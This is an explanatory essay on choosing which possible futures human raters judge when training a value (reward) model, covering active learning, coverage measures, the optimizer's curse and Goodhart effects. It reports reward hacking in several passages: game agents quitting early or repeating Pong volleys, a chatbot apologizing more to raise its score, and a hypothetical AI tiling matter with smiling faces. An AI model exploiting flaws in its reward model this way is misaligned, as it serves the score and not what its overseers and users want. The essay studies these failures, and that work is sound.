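# Choosing which possible futures to ask people about when training a model of human values

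## How a value model is trained on judgments of possible futures

A value model is a computer model that predicts how people would judge a possible future. It takes a described, simulated or generated course of events and returns a number, which should be higher for futures people would judge to be better. Engineers train it by showing people some futures, recording their judgments, and adjusting the model until its scores fit those judgments. Most papers call the result a reward model, and call the wider practice of training an AI system with it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

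Judging futures takes time, so raters (the people who give the judgments) see only a tiny share of the futures the model will later have to score. A person or an algorithm must choose which ones. If the choice is poor, the model can be badly wrong about a future nobody asked about, even if it is right about every future that was checked. Much of the theory for making this choice comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learning program selects its own training examples.

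Learning from judgments is attractive because people can often recognize a good outcome without being able to define one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to define success at that task in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Hand-written scoring rules have also gone wrong. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list several cases, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

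### The training loop

Training is a loop that starts with a supply of candidate futures. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, so their candidates were trajectories, the sequences of observations and actions the learning agent produced as it walked or played. They cut these into clips of one to two seconds. For a chatbot, a candidate is an answer to a prompt.

The next step is to choose what to ask. A query is a single request for a judgment, and a project's query budget is the total number of judgments it can collect. An acquisition rule is a formula that ranks candidate queries by how useful an answer would be. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they intended to show, and kept the pairs on which three separately trained value models disagreed most.

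Raters then either score one future on a scale or say which of two is better. In the 2017 experiments, they could also call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, in which case the team dropped the pair from the data. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The team used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. But neither kind of answer directly measures a fixed preference. Kaufmann and colleagues review psychological research indicating that people often construct a preference while answering, so the wording and order of the questions can change what they report. This effect matters more for a written scenario about the next century than for a clip of a robot.

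Engineers fit the value model to the answers, then use an optimizer to search for the future, plan or output that the model scores highest. In the robot and Atari experiments, the optimizer was a reinforcement learning algorithm, which changes the agent's behaviour by trial and error to raise its total score. Chatbot developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which the optimizer maximizes the score minus this penalty, because without it the optimizer may exploit weaknesses of the value model. A much simpler optimizer generates several answers, say eight, and keeps the one with the highest score.

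The improved agent behaves differently, which produces new candidates to compare, and the process repeats. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons to train agents that performed nearly as well as the same kind of agent with direct access to the task's true score. On the Atari games, they used 5,500 comparisons and got more mixed results.

### From comparisons to scores

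A comparison only reveals which of two futures the rater preferred, while the optimizer needs a number for each. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of futures A and B. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

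Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' answers as probable as possible. If the rater in the example picks A, the adjustment widens the gap only a little, because the model already gave that answer a 73% probability; picking B causes an adjustment nearly three times as large in the other direction. Raters also sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, which the plain formula does not account for. The model in the 2017 experiments therefore includes a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

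The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify only relative scores. Even if a value model fit a million comparisons perfectly, we couldn't tell from its scores whether the best of those futures is good or merely the least bad. Ratings on a fixed scale avoid this problem, but they are inconsistent, which is why comparisons were attractive.

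The model is also used differently from how it is trained. It is trained to predict comparisons between the futures in the data, but an optimizer then uses its scores to steer, possibly towards futures unlike any in the data. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch may lead to worse behaviour than the model's predictive accuracy would suggest.

### Where the queries come from

Queries can come from a fixed pool. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the typical arrangement, in which an algorithm ranks all the cases in a large existing collection of unlabelled cases and asks about those ranked highest. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies this approach to chatbots, selecting pairs of answers from a pool. The resulting value models chose better answers to new prompts than those trained using five alternative methods, including random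 sampling. Two other AI reward models judged which answers were better, so this was not a test against people's judgments. A pool keeps the questions sensible because every item came from a real source, but it doesn't cover cases its compilers left out.

An algorithm can instead generate queries from scratch, which removes that limit, but the queries may not make sense. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had a neural network generate images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognizable symbol. A program that generates futures could similarly produce scenarios too incoherent for a rater's answer to mean anything. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical trajectories and can keep them close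 to what is realistic under a learned model of the environment.

The most common practice in reinforcement learning is to ask people about whatever the current system produces. Such queries are called on-policy, a policy being the agent's rule for choosing actions. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the agent finishes an episode, finds the moments in it about which it was most uncertain, and requests feedback on only those. The argument for this practice is that it avoids collecting labels on situations the system will never enter, which would not improve its behavior.

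The 2017 experiments give a reason to keep asking people for comparisons as the system changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the value model captured only part of what the task required. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. Comparisons collected during training would have included those volleys.

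On-policy queries only cover situations the system already reaches, so dangers it has not yet met get no labels. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which the agent must choose between visiting situations that look good now and visiting ones that may be bad but would provide more information for training the value model.

These sources mix in practice, as when a chatbot writes a batch of candidate answers that then serves as a small pool. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, score a set of candidate answers and choose a promising one plus a rival for the rater to compare it with. The most useful pair doesn't have to contain the best answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pipeline for collecting chatbot comparisons on a limited budget, reports that picking the best response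 and picking the most informative pair are different problems.

### When random choice is wasteful

Picking queries at random works better than one might expect. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that rules based on the model's uncertainty usually beat random choice, but that random choice has done about as well in some experiments. In Christiano and colleagues' tests, selecting queries by disagreement hurt performance on some tasks.

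A toy example in Settles shows how choosing which points to label can improve accuracy. A program had to learn to separate two overlapping clusters with 400 points in total. It reached an accuracy of 0.7 with labels for 30 random points, and 0.9 with labels for 30 points it selected near its own dividing line. Points near the line were not especially scarce in that data, though, so a larger random sample would have included plenty of them.

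Random sampling is less effective when informative cases are rare. If one candidate in a thousand would teach the model something new, a random sampler needs a thousand queries on average to find the first one. With 700 queries, as in the robot experiments, it would find none about half the time (0.999^700 ≈ 0.50). If the informative cases are one in a hundred thousand, even 5,500 random queries would find none about 95% of the time.

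Reddy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will hit the people on its track unless someone diverts it to a track where it will hit somebody else. A consequentialist value function counts the people harmed, while a deontological one forbids steering the train into a person who would otherwise have been safe. Suppose that in nearly all the training scenes, either one track is empty or fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. Both functions favour the empty track in the first kind of scene and staying on course in the second. A rater could label thousands of these scenes, and every label would be consistent with both functions.

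The consequentialist and deontological functions disagree only when more people stand on the current track and at least one person stands on the other. The consequentialist function then favours diverting the train and the deontological one does not, so a reliable answer about one such scene would distinguish them, which thousands of ordinary labels could not. Settles defines the region of uncertainty as the cases on which two models of the same type can disagree even though they agree on every label so far. Outside this region, every model that fits the data predicts the same answer, so if raters make no mistakes, paying for a label there only confirms that prediction.

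### Thirty questions about a future

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from tests on things far smaller than a whole future. The 2017 raters watched clips of at most two seconds. In the ReQueST experiments, simulated users supplied the labels, and each label covered a single step from one state to the next. Cercola and colleagues tested their method on a standard mathematical test function and on a language model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. These results can show that one way of choosing queries beats another on the same task, but they give little idea of how well a person can judge decades of events from a description. Reddy and colleagues warn that users may be unable to evaluate long-term decisions, such as how to manage a public transit system.

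Christiano and colleagues use judgments of short clips to guide an entire game by having the value model score each moment and adding up the scores. This also assumes that the value of a trajectory is the sum of the values of its moments, which may not hold for whole futures. People might accept twenty years of hardship that end in recovery, but judge the same years differently if they end in collapse.

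In a simplified, invented example that keeps some of the structure of whole futures, the world a century from now is described by the answers to thirty yes/no questions. These include whether most people live past ninety, whether a single authority monitors all private communication, whether citizens can vote that authority out, and whether people are free to emigrate. Thirty answers allow 2^30 different futures, a little over a billion. A rater who spent five seconds on each would need about 170 years, working nonstop.

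The simplest value model for these futures gives each feature a weight and adds the weights of the features present. It has thirty unknowns instead of a billion. Liu and colleagues describe the same additive form for chatbots, with thousands of numbers from inside a language model in place of the thirty answers. In a comparison, any feature that both futures share cancels out. If people are free to emigrate in every future the raters see, no number of comparisons will show how much the raters care about emigration.

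An additive model is also the wrong kind of model when conditions interact. Suppose people mildly dislike universal monitoring as long as they can vote or leave, but regard it as a catastrophe if they can do neither. No set of thirty weights can express that exactly. A more flexible model could, but it would need to be trained on judgments of futures that combine all three conditions. If each condition holds independently in one in ten of the futures in the pool, all three occur together in only one in a thousand, although they occur together in an eighth of the whole space, or about 134 million of the billion possible futures.

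## What it means to cover a space of futures

Coverage is the extent to which the futures people have judged constrain a value model's scores on all the others. The word can stand for four different properties, and a set of queries can have one of them while lacking the rest:

- Geometric coverage means that every possible future lies within a set distance of one that a rater judged.
- Distributional coverage means that the futures the optimizer will reach are not much rarer in the training data than they are in use.
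- Hypothesis coverage means that the answers rule out every rival value function, a value function being any rule that gives each future a score.
- Decision coverage means that the remaining doubt would not change the choice.

The invented world of thirty yes/no questions, with its 1.07 billion possible futures, is simple enough to show what each of these costs.

### Distance to the nearest judged future

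Geometric coverage needs a way to measure the distance between futures. When each future is described by thirty answers, the simplest measure is the number of questions on which two futures differ. The covering number for a given radius is the smallest number of futures people must judge so that every possible future is within that radius of a judged one.

Such a set is useful if a future's value changes gradually as its answers change. Suppose that changing one answer never changes the value by more than 2 points. If a future differs from a judged one on three answers, their values are then within 6 points of each other. Without some limit of this kind, we can't use the judgment of one future to estimate the value of a nearby one.

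If a project uses 10,000 queries to ask about 10,000 different futures, raters see about 0.001% of the space. Counting near misses still leaves most of the space uncovered. For each future, 31,931 futures (including itself) differ from it on at most four answers. Even if no two of these neighbourhoods overlapped, 10,000 of them would contain only about 319 million futures, or 30% of the total. At least 70% of all futures would differ from every judged one on five or more questions.

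Features measured on a scale are no easier to cover. Dividing ten features that each run from 0 to 1 into steps of 0.1 gives a grid of 10^10 (ten billion) cells, and a rater who spent five seconds on each would need about 1,600 years. The cells still aren't very small, since opposite corners are 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32 apart. Halving the step would multiply the number of cells by 1,024.

### Every pair of features in eight futures

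A far smaller set of queries can show raters every small combination of features, even though very few possible futures closely resemble any of the queries. Software testers use such sets because a program with many settings has too many configurations to test one by one. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines a covering array of strength t as a table of zeros and ones in which, for any t columns, every possible combination of values appears in some row. Here each column would be a feature and each row a future for raters to judge.

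For pairs of features, mathematicians know the exact minimum number of futures. It is the smallest n for which the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ (half of n, rounded up) things from n − 1 is at least the number of features. Seven futures are enough for up to 15 features and eight for up to 35, so 30 features need eight.

Lawrence and colleagues describe a set of eight futures in which any two of the thirty features appear in all four combinations of yes and no. In the first future, every answer is no. Across the other seven, each feature gets a yes in exactly four, and no two features get the same four. This is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four futures out of seven. Any two features are both no in the first future. They are both yes in at least one other, because two sets of four can't fit into seven futures without overlapping. And since the two sets are the same size but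 differ, each feature is also yes in some future where the other is no.

Eight futures can still miss a combination of three features. Suppose universal monitoring holds in futures 2, 3, 4 and 5, citizens can vote the monitoring authority out in 2, 3, 6 and 7, and people are free to emigrate in 4, 5, 6 and 8. For any two of these features, raters see futures with both, with neither, and with each one alone. But they never see universal monitoring in a world where people can neither vote the authority out nor leave, which is the combination they would regard as a catastrophe.

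Showing every combination of three answers takes more futures, though still not many. A future with random answers has a one-in-eight chance of containing any particular combination of three. There are 32,480 such combinations, and 78 random futures miss fewer than one of them on average, so some set of 78 must miss none. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, give the general formula for this bound, which is about 1,110 futures for combinations of six. They also cite research on real software systems indicating that testing all pairs of settings would find 70% of the faults, and testing all triples 90%. Testing every combination of six was enough to find all the faults in the systems examined.

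We don't know whether people's values depend on equally small combinations. A rater also gives only a single judgment of a whole future, which does not show which features were responsible for it. Eight ratings cannot determine thirty separate weights, so a set of futures that shows every pair can leave the weights of even the simplest additive value model undetermined.

### Rare in training, common in use

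An optimizer will not visit all billion futures, so it might be enough to cover the ones it will reach. Write μ(y) for the probability of future y in the training data and π(y) for the probability that the optimizer produces it. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, say that the data cover the optimizer's policy if there is a constant C such that

π(y) / μ(y) ≤ C for every future y

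Coverage can be measured by a density ratio, C, which is the largest ratio of a future's probability in use to its probability in training. The value model's average error in use is at most C times its average error on the training distribution, so when C is small, low error in training means low error in use. If the optimizer reaches even one future that has no chance of appearing in the training data, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

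Suppose that one in a thousand training futures combines universal monitoring with no vote and no emigration, and that the optimizer produces this combination half the time. If the futures are otherwise distributed alike, the largest ratio of a future's probability in use to its probability in training is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. A value model that is off by 10 points on these futures and exact everywhere else has an average error of 0.01 in training but 5 in use.

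The largest ratio can be a strict measure, because one odd future is enough to raise it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also uses a less strict coefficient, the sum of π(y)²/μ(y) over all futures. The average error in use is at most the square root of the product of this coefficient and the average squared error in training. In the example, the coefficient is about 250, so the limit is √(250 × 0.1) = 5, which matches the actual error.

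Either version requires someone to say which policies the data should cover. Song and colleagues call the strictest condition global coverage, in which the bound must hold for every possible policy. In the thirty-question world, no way of sampling futures can keep that bound small, because at least one future must have a probability of at most one in 1.07 billion. An optimizer that always produced that future would make the ratio at least 1.07 billion.

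A weaker condition requires coverage only for policies close to the system's starting behaviour. Developers usually measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's outputs. Song and colleagues warn that this average can be small even when the largest ratio is very large. Suppose the original system produces some output once in a million tries and the new one once in a hundred, with all other outputs in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the ratio for that output is 10,000. A penalty on KL divergence therefore limits how often the system produces rare futures, but it doesn't guarantee that raters have judged anything like them.

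Covering the single best policy would be enough if we knew what it was. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the coefficient for this policy cannot be computed exactly from data, because its definition refers to a policy nobody knows yet. Engineers have to use approximate diagnostics instead, such as the effective sample size. They can also keep asking about the current system's outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that futures that become more common in use also become more common in the training data.

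An optimizer that relies too heavily on its data can choose badly even when the data cover the best options well. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a problem with three options in which the best option makes up more than half of the data, but a bad option appears so rarely that it can look good by luck. If an option's true score is one point lower than another's, the Bradley–Terry formula still gives it a 27% chance of winning a single comparison. They prove that several standard training methods have at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 on this problem.

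### Ruling out rival value functions

A value model can also be right about a future that is very different from every future in the data. Suppose the true value function in the thirty-question world is additive, and raters give exact scores. They rate the future in which every answer is no, and then the thirty futures with exactly one yes. Subtracting the first rating from each of the others gives all thirty weights. The model can then correctly score the future in which every answer is yes, although that future differs from the nearest rated one on 29 questions and has no chance of appearing in the data. These 31 ratings give hypothesis coverage even though geometric coverage is very poor and the density ratio is infinite.

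*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) states the general version of this problem. It starts with a list of hypotheses and a list of tests, and assumes that no two hypotheses predict the same outcome on every test. Running all the tests would therefore leave exactly one hypothesis, and the task is to identify it with as little testing as possible. For a value model, the hypotheses are value functions and the tests are queries. Raters make mistakes, so their answers can make a value function very improbable but can't rule it out.

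Some theoretical measures of coverage use this kind of structure. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, contrasts data that spread out in every direction of the feature space with data that gather around a line. Data around a line don't show how value changes at right angles to it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) quantifies coverage by comparing how much the features vary under two policies. The resulting number can be much smaller than the largest density ratio, because an unseen output may still be a new mixture of familiar features.

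This works only if the true value function is among the hypotheses. If universal monitoring is a catastrophe only where people can neither vote nor leave, no additive function fits. One of the thirty-one judged futures has universal monitoring and a no to every other question. Raters give it a terrible score, and the additive model attributes all of the harm to monitoring. It then lowers the score of every monitored future by the same amount, including those whose citizens can vote and leave. Only one set of weights fits the raters' scores, so there is no second set whose different predictions would expose the mistake.

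More data does not necessarily fix this. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without building a separate value model. In one of the paper's examples, a model that cannot represent the true scores can learn either the right ranking or its opposite from unlimited comparisons, depending on how often each pair of responses appears. The paper concludes that global coverage is not sufficient for reaching the best policy. Song and colleagues had proved that global coverage is both necessary and sufficient for methods like DPO, but such a guarantee requires a model that can represent the right answer.

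A richer set of hypotheses avoids the mistake but has more unknowns. Allowing every pair of features to interact raises the number from 31 (counting the baseline) to 466, and allowing triples as well raises it to 4,526. With no restrictions, each of the billion futures has its own unknown value, so judging one gives no information about the rest.

### Settling only the doubts that matter

Someone who only needs to make a choice may not need to know the exact value function. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) groups hypotheses into regions, one for each possible decision, containing all the hypotheses under which that decision would succeed. Testing can stop once all the remaining hypotheses lie in a single region. For example, a doctor doesn't need to tell two infections apart if the same drug cures both. Identifying the exact hypothesis is the special case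 in which every hypothesis has its own region.

Covering a space of futures can require little. In the trolley problem, the consequentialist and deontological functions disagree on some scenes, but a train that will never encounter those scenes can act well without anyone finding out which function is right.

However, decision coverage can disappear when a new option arrives. Suppose two value functions fit all the raters' answers. One scores future A at 10 and future B at 4, and the other scores them at 8 and 7. Both choose A, so another query wouldn't change the choice. Then an optimizer finds future D, which the first function scores at 12 and the second at −50. The answers still fit both functions, so D could be an improvement on A or a disaster. An optimizer that searches a large space constantly finds options like this.

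Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply this reasoning to comparisons of robot trajectories and texts. A common rule is to choose the query expected to reveal most about the value function's parameters. They argue that this can waste queries, because many parameter settings lead to the same behaviour. In their method, the designer defines what counts as agreement between two value functions, such as ranking trajectories in the same order. The method samples pairs of value functions that fit the answers so far and chooses the query whose answer should leave such pairs in closest agreement. They tested it on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and language datasets, and report improvements of up to 85% over the common rule at learning value functions that transfer to new settings.

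When people judge whole futures, the measure of agreement should give weight to the futures an optimizer might select, even if they are a tiny share of the space. Ellis and colleagues say that a parameter that matters for only a small subset of trajectories is less important, because it won't affect most comparisons. That is reasonable if the goal is to rank typical trajectories, but an optimizer searches for the highest-scoring future, which may be in that small subset.

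### Rules that spread queries out

Many selection rules target geometric coverage directly, often because this doesn't require a value model. Core-set selection, for example, chooses a small set of examples to represent a large pool. A common version starts with one judged future and repeatedly adds the candidate whose nearest chosen future is farthest away. The largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen future is then at most twice the minimum possible for a set of the same size.

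In the thirty-question world, the rule might start with the future in which every answer is no, then choose the one in which every answer is yes, and then one with fifteen of each. About 155 million futures have fifteen of each, and all of them are equally far from the first two. The rule therefore doesn't favor one that tests monitoring without political rights over any other.

Quality-diversity search selects for high value as well as variety. It sorts candidates into cells according to a few descriptors, such as wealth and political freedom, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. The result is a collection of futures that the value model rates highly for different reasons. Showing these to raters could expose several kinds of overrated futures, but the designer has to choose the descriptors, and if two dangerous futures fall in the same cell, at most one is kept. Designers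 can also use novelty to generate queries from scratch, as in one of ReQueST's rules.

Planners working under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, face a similar selection problem because their computer simulations produce far more scenarios than decision makers can study. Lempert (2020) contrasts two ways to choose among them. Scenario discovery picks the scenarios that best separate futures in which a proposed policy meets its goals from futures in which it fails. Scenario diversity picks a small set of scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible. The first is close to decision coverage and the second to geometric coverage.

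*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combines the two approaches in a single optimization. There is some evidence that this kind of selection helps. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) searched for good strategies using scenarios chosen for both policy relevance and diversity, and found more robust strategies than a search based on a single reference scenario did. Because they compared several well-chosen scenarios with only one, their result does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing the scenarios for diversity.

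When people choose scenarios themselves, they also leave gaps that a diversity rule can reveal. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) describe two common faults of scenario sets: either all the scenarios stay close to business as usual, or the set mixes cautious and extreme ones arbitrarily. They also found that existing storylines used in climate research were less diverse than they could have been. Carlsen and Talebian later rated the scenario sets they assessed as fairly diverse, but raised the concern that adding scenarios may add redundancy as well as coverage. All of this work concerns conditions for testing a policy, so using the methods to collect judgments of value would be a new application.

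### Who supplies the features

All these diversity rules depend on a distance measure, and the measure can miss what people care about. Suppose two futures both have universal monitoring and no vote, and of thirty questions about them, only whether people are free to emigrate has a different answer. Raters mildly dislike the future that allows emigration and regard the one that forbids it as a catastrophe. Because the two futures differ by the smallest possible amount, a rule that favours distant candidates would rank the second last once raters had judged the first.

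A diversity rule can also fail in the opposite way, by wasting queries on two futures that differ in fifteen details nobody cares about. Giving important features more weight when measuring the distance between futures could fix this, but the weights would have to come from an early guess, because the project is asking people questions to learn which features are important.

Engineers make part of this choice when they write the list of questions, without querying anyone. If ten of the thirty questions concern technology and only one concerns emigration, technology counts ten times as much in the distance. Features missing from the list don't count at all. Suppose people in one future are content because their lives are good, and in another because the authorities put a drug in the water. If no question covers the cause of their contentment, the two futures have identical answers and a distance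 of zero. Raters who read full descriptions might give them opposite judgments, but the value model would have to treat the difference as noise.

Adding the missing question would double the number of possible futures to about 2.1 billion, but it would not increase the number needed to show every pair of features, because eight futures can cover up to 35 features. A good list of questions may therefore help more than asking people about more futures.

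For text, the features are usually numbers from inside a language model. Liu and colleagues count 768 of them for the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, and 12,288 for the larger GPT-3. These features come from training to predict the next word, so the distances they give between texts may not match differences in value. Two long descriptions of the next century that differ only in a clause about emigration may lie very close together. Developers often adjust the whole network when they fit the value model, which can bring the features closer to what raters care about, but only for distinctions that the judged examples contain.

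The choice of features affects estimates of rarity as well as geometric coverage. Two long descriptions of a future will almost never match word for word, so estimating how rare a kind of future is requires a way to group similar ones. The features also limit which value functions the model can represent, and so which rival value functions it can rule out. One inexpensive check is to ask people to write pairs of futures that differ in a single detail but greatly in value, and see whether the chosen features distinguish them. If they don't, the project needs better features before it collects more answers.

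## Why an optimizer finds what the raters never judged

If an optimizer picked futures at random, a value model's mistakes about rare ones would seldom matter. But an optimizer looks for the highest score. A future can score highly because people would like it or because the model overrates it, and the worst overrating tends to occur where the model had no judgments to learn from. The argument that this makes optimization dangerous has five premises:

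1. Any finite set of answers leaves the scores of some futures unconstrained.
2. The value model scores some of those futures too high.
3. An optimizer selects high scores, so it tends to select futures that the model scores too high.
4. Some of those futures are bad.
5. The optimizer can reach them.

If all five hold, an optimizer can choose a bad future because nobody judged anything like it. But none of them always holds, and the danger depends on how often they fail.

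### Mistakes the answers do not rule out

Value models often generalize well, so gaps in the raters' answers may not matter. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small value model on 20,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, using two larger AI reward models instead of human raters. The small model picked the better answer in 87% of the pairs held back for testing.

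Those test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the model is right about rare cases. If one future in a thousand has universal monitoring, no voting and no emigration, a model could get every pair containing such a future wrong and still get 99.8% of all pairs right.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that three kinds of error guarantee that a trained model deviates from its intended objective, even if the developers specified that objective perfectly. As these terms are usually defined, approximation error arises when no setting of the model's parameters fits the truth, estimation error when the data are limited, and optimization error when training stops short of the best fit. This argument supports the claim that a value model will be wrong somewhere, but it doesn't establish how large the errors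 are or whether an optimizer will find them.

If the value people place on futures changes gradually from one future to the next, the model's errors are limited. Suppose again that changing one of the thirty answers never changes a future's value by more than 2 points, and that the value model obeys the same limit and is exact on every judged future. A future that differs from the nearest judged one on five answers could then be worth 10 points less than that one while the model scores it 10 points higher, an error of 20 points. With 10,000 judged futures, at least 70% of possible futures differ from every judged one on five or more answers. The 2-point limit also fails in the cases that matter most, such as the one where closing the borders turns a mildly disliked future into a catastrophe.

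If the model scored every unfamiliar future too low, the optimizer would miss some good ones but would not choose a bad one by mistake. Engineers can build in this pessimism, as a later section explains. Without it, the model can overrate some futures and underrate others. If each of ten unjudged futures is independently as likely to be overrated as underrated, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1,023 in 1,024.

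An error does no harm if it is the same for every future. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. Errors matter when they differ between futures, and many of these correlate with a feature that an optimizer can increase. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A chatbot trained against that model could raise its score by apologizing more, whether or not its answers improved.

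### A thousand equally good futures

Selection can produce overrating even when the value model is unbiased. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, all with a true value of zero. Raters judged 990 of them, and the model's errors on those have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 0.1. Nobody judged the other ten, and the model's errors on those have a standard deviation of 1. All the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero.

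The highest score among the 990 judged futures will be about 0.32. Each of the 10 unjudged futures has a 37% chance of beating that, so the chance that none of them does is 0.63^10, or about 1%. An unjudged future therefore gets the top score about 99% of the time, even though only 1% of the futures are unjudged. The top-scoring future scores about 1.5 on average, but its actual value is zero.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is then worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. This gap grows with the number of options. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for thirty options.

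The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the disappointment for three options at increasing separations. With a separation of one standard deviation, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the 0.22 they had originally published. With a separation of three standard deviations, it is the best one 98% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

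Likewise, in the example with 1,000 futures, one of the ten unjudged futures still gets the top score about 62% of the time if each is worth 1 point less than the rest, but less than 0.5% of the time if each is worth 3 points less. So a small number of moderately uncertain scores would rarely lead an optimizer to a future much worse than the alternatives.

If the search covers 10,000 unjudged futures instead of ten, each worth 3 points less than the judged ones, an unjudged future gets the top score about 99% of the time. Ten thousand is a tiny fraction of the billion futures in the thirty-question world. The calculation assumes independent errors, but a value model usually makes similar errors on similar futures. If all 10,000 shared the same error, an unjudged future would be no more likely to get the top score than if there were only one.

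Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy: adjusting each estimate for its uncertainty before choosing. Suppose the true values of futures are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. A score with a standard error of 1 should then be shrunk to a fifth of its size, because 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. A score with a standard error of 0.1 keeps 96% of its size. If an unjudged future scores 1.5 with the larger error, its expected value is 0.3. A judged future that scores 0.4 with the smaller error has an expected value of 0.38, so it is the better choice.

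This works if we know how uncertain each score is and how good futures usually are, but a value model's scores don't come with that information. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds that a wide enough search will also find places where the uncertainty estimates are wrong. An unjudged future that wrongly looks well understood would keep its inflated score.

### When an overrated future is a bad one

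In the first version of the example, every future was equally good, so the optimizer lost nothing by choosing one that was overrated. The argument shows a danger only if overrating leads to worse choices.

Under some assumptions it never does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true value plus independent noise, where both follow a normal distribution. If both also average zero, then

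expected true value, given the score = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

Here Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. If values and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score adds half a point of expected value. More optimization then always improves the expected result, though the result is never expected to be as good as the score suggests. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a similar observation: when only a measure correlated with value is visible, picking the option that scores highest on it can be the best available strategy and will probably give a good result.

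The formula assumes noise of the same size everywhere. If bad options have noisier scores than good ones, the result can reverse. Arbital's example has five actions worth 10 each, with an error of 2, and five worth −20 each, with an error of 100. The best-looking good action will score about 12. Each bad action has a 37% chance of beating that, so a bad action gets the top score about 90% of the time. If raters mostly judge ordinary, acceptable futures, a value model may likewise have small errors on the good options and large ones on everything else.

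Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call these two situations regressional and extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise alone, and they consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Extremal Goodhart occurs because worlds where the measure takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary worlds where people observed that the measure tracked the goal. For a value model, the ordinary worlds are the futures in the training data.

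An optimizer can also find a bad future without any noise. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who considers the options they can think of, sees that a good one scores highest, and concludes that an optimizer will choose it. But the optimizer searches a larger set, which includes an option the programmer never considered that scores even higher and is much worse. In the article's main example, the programmer rewards an AI for producing smiles, expecting it to make people happy, but the AI converts all the matter it can reach into microscopic smiling faces.

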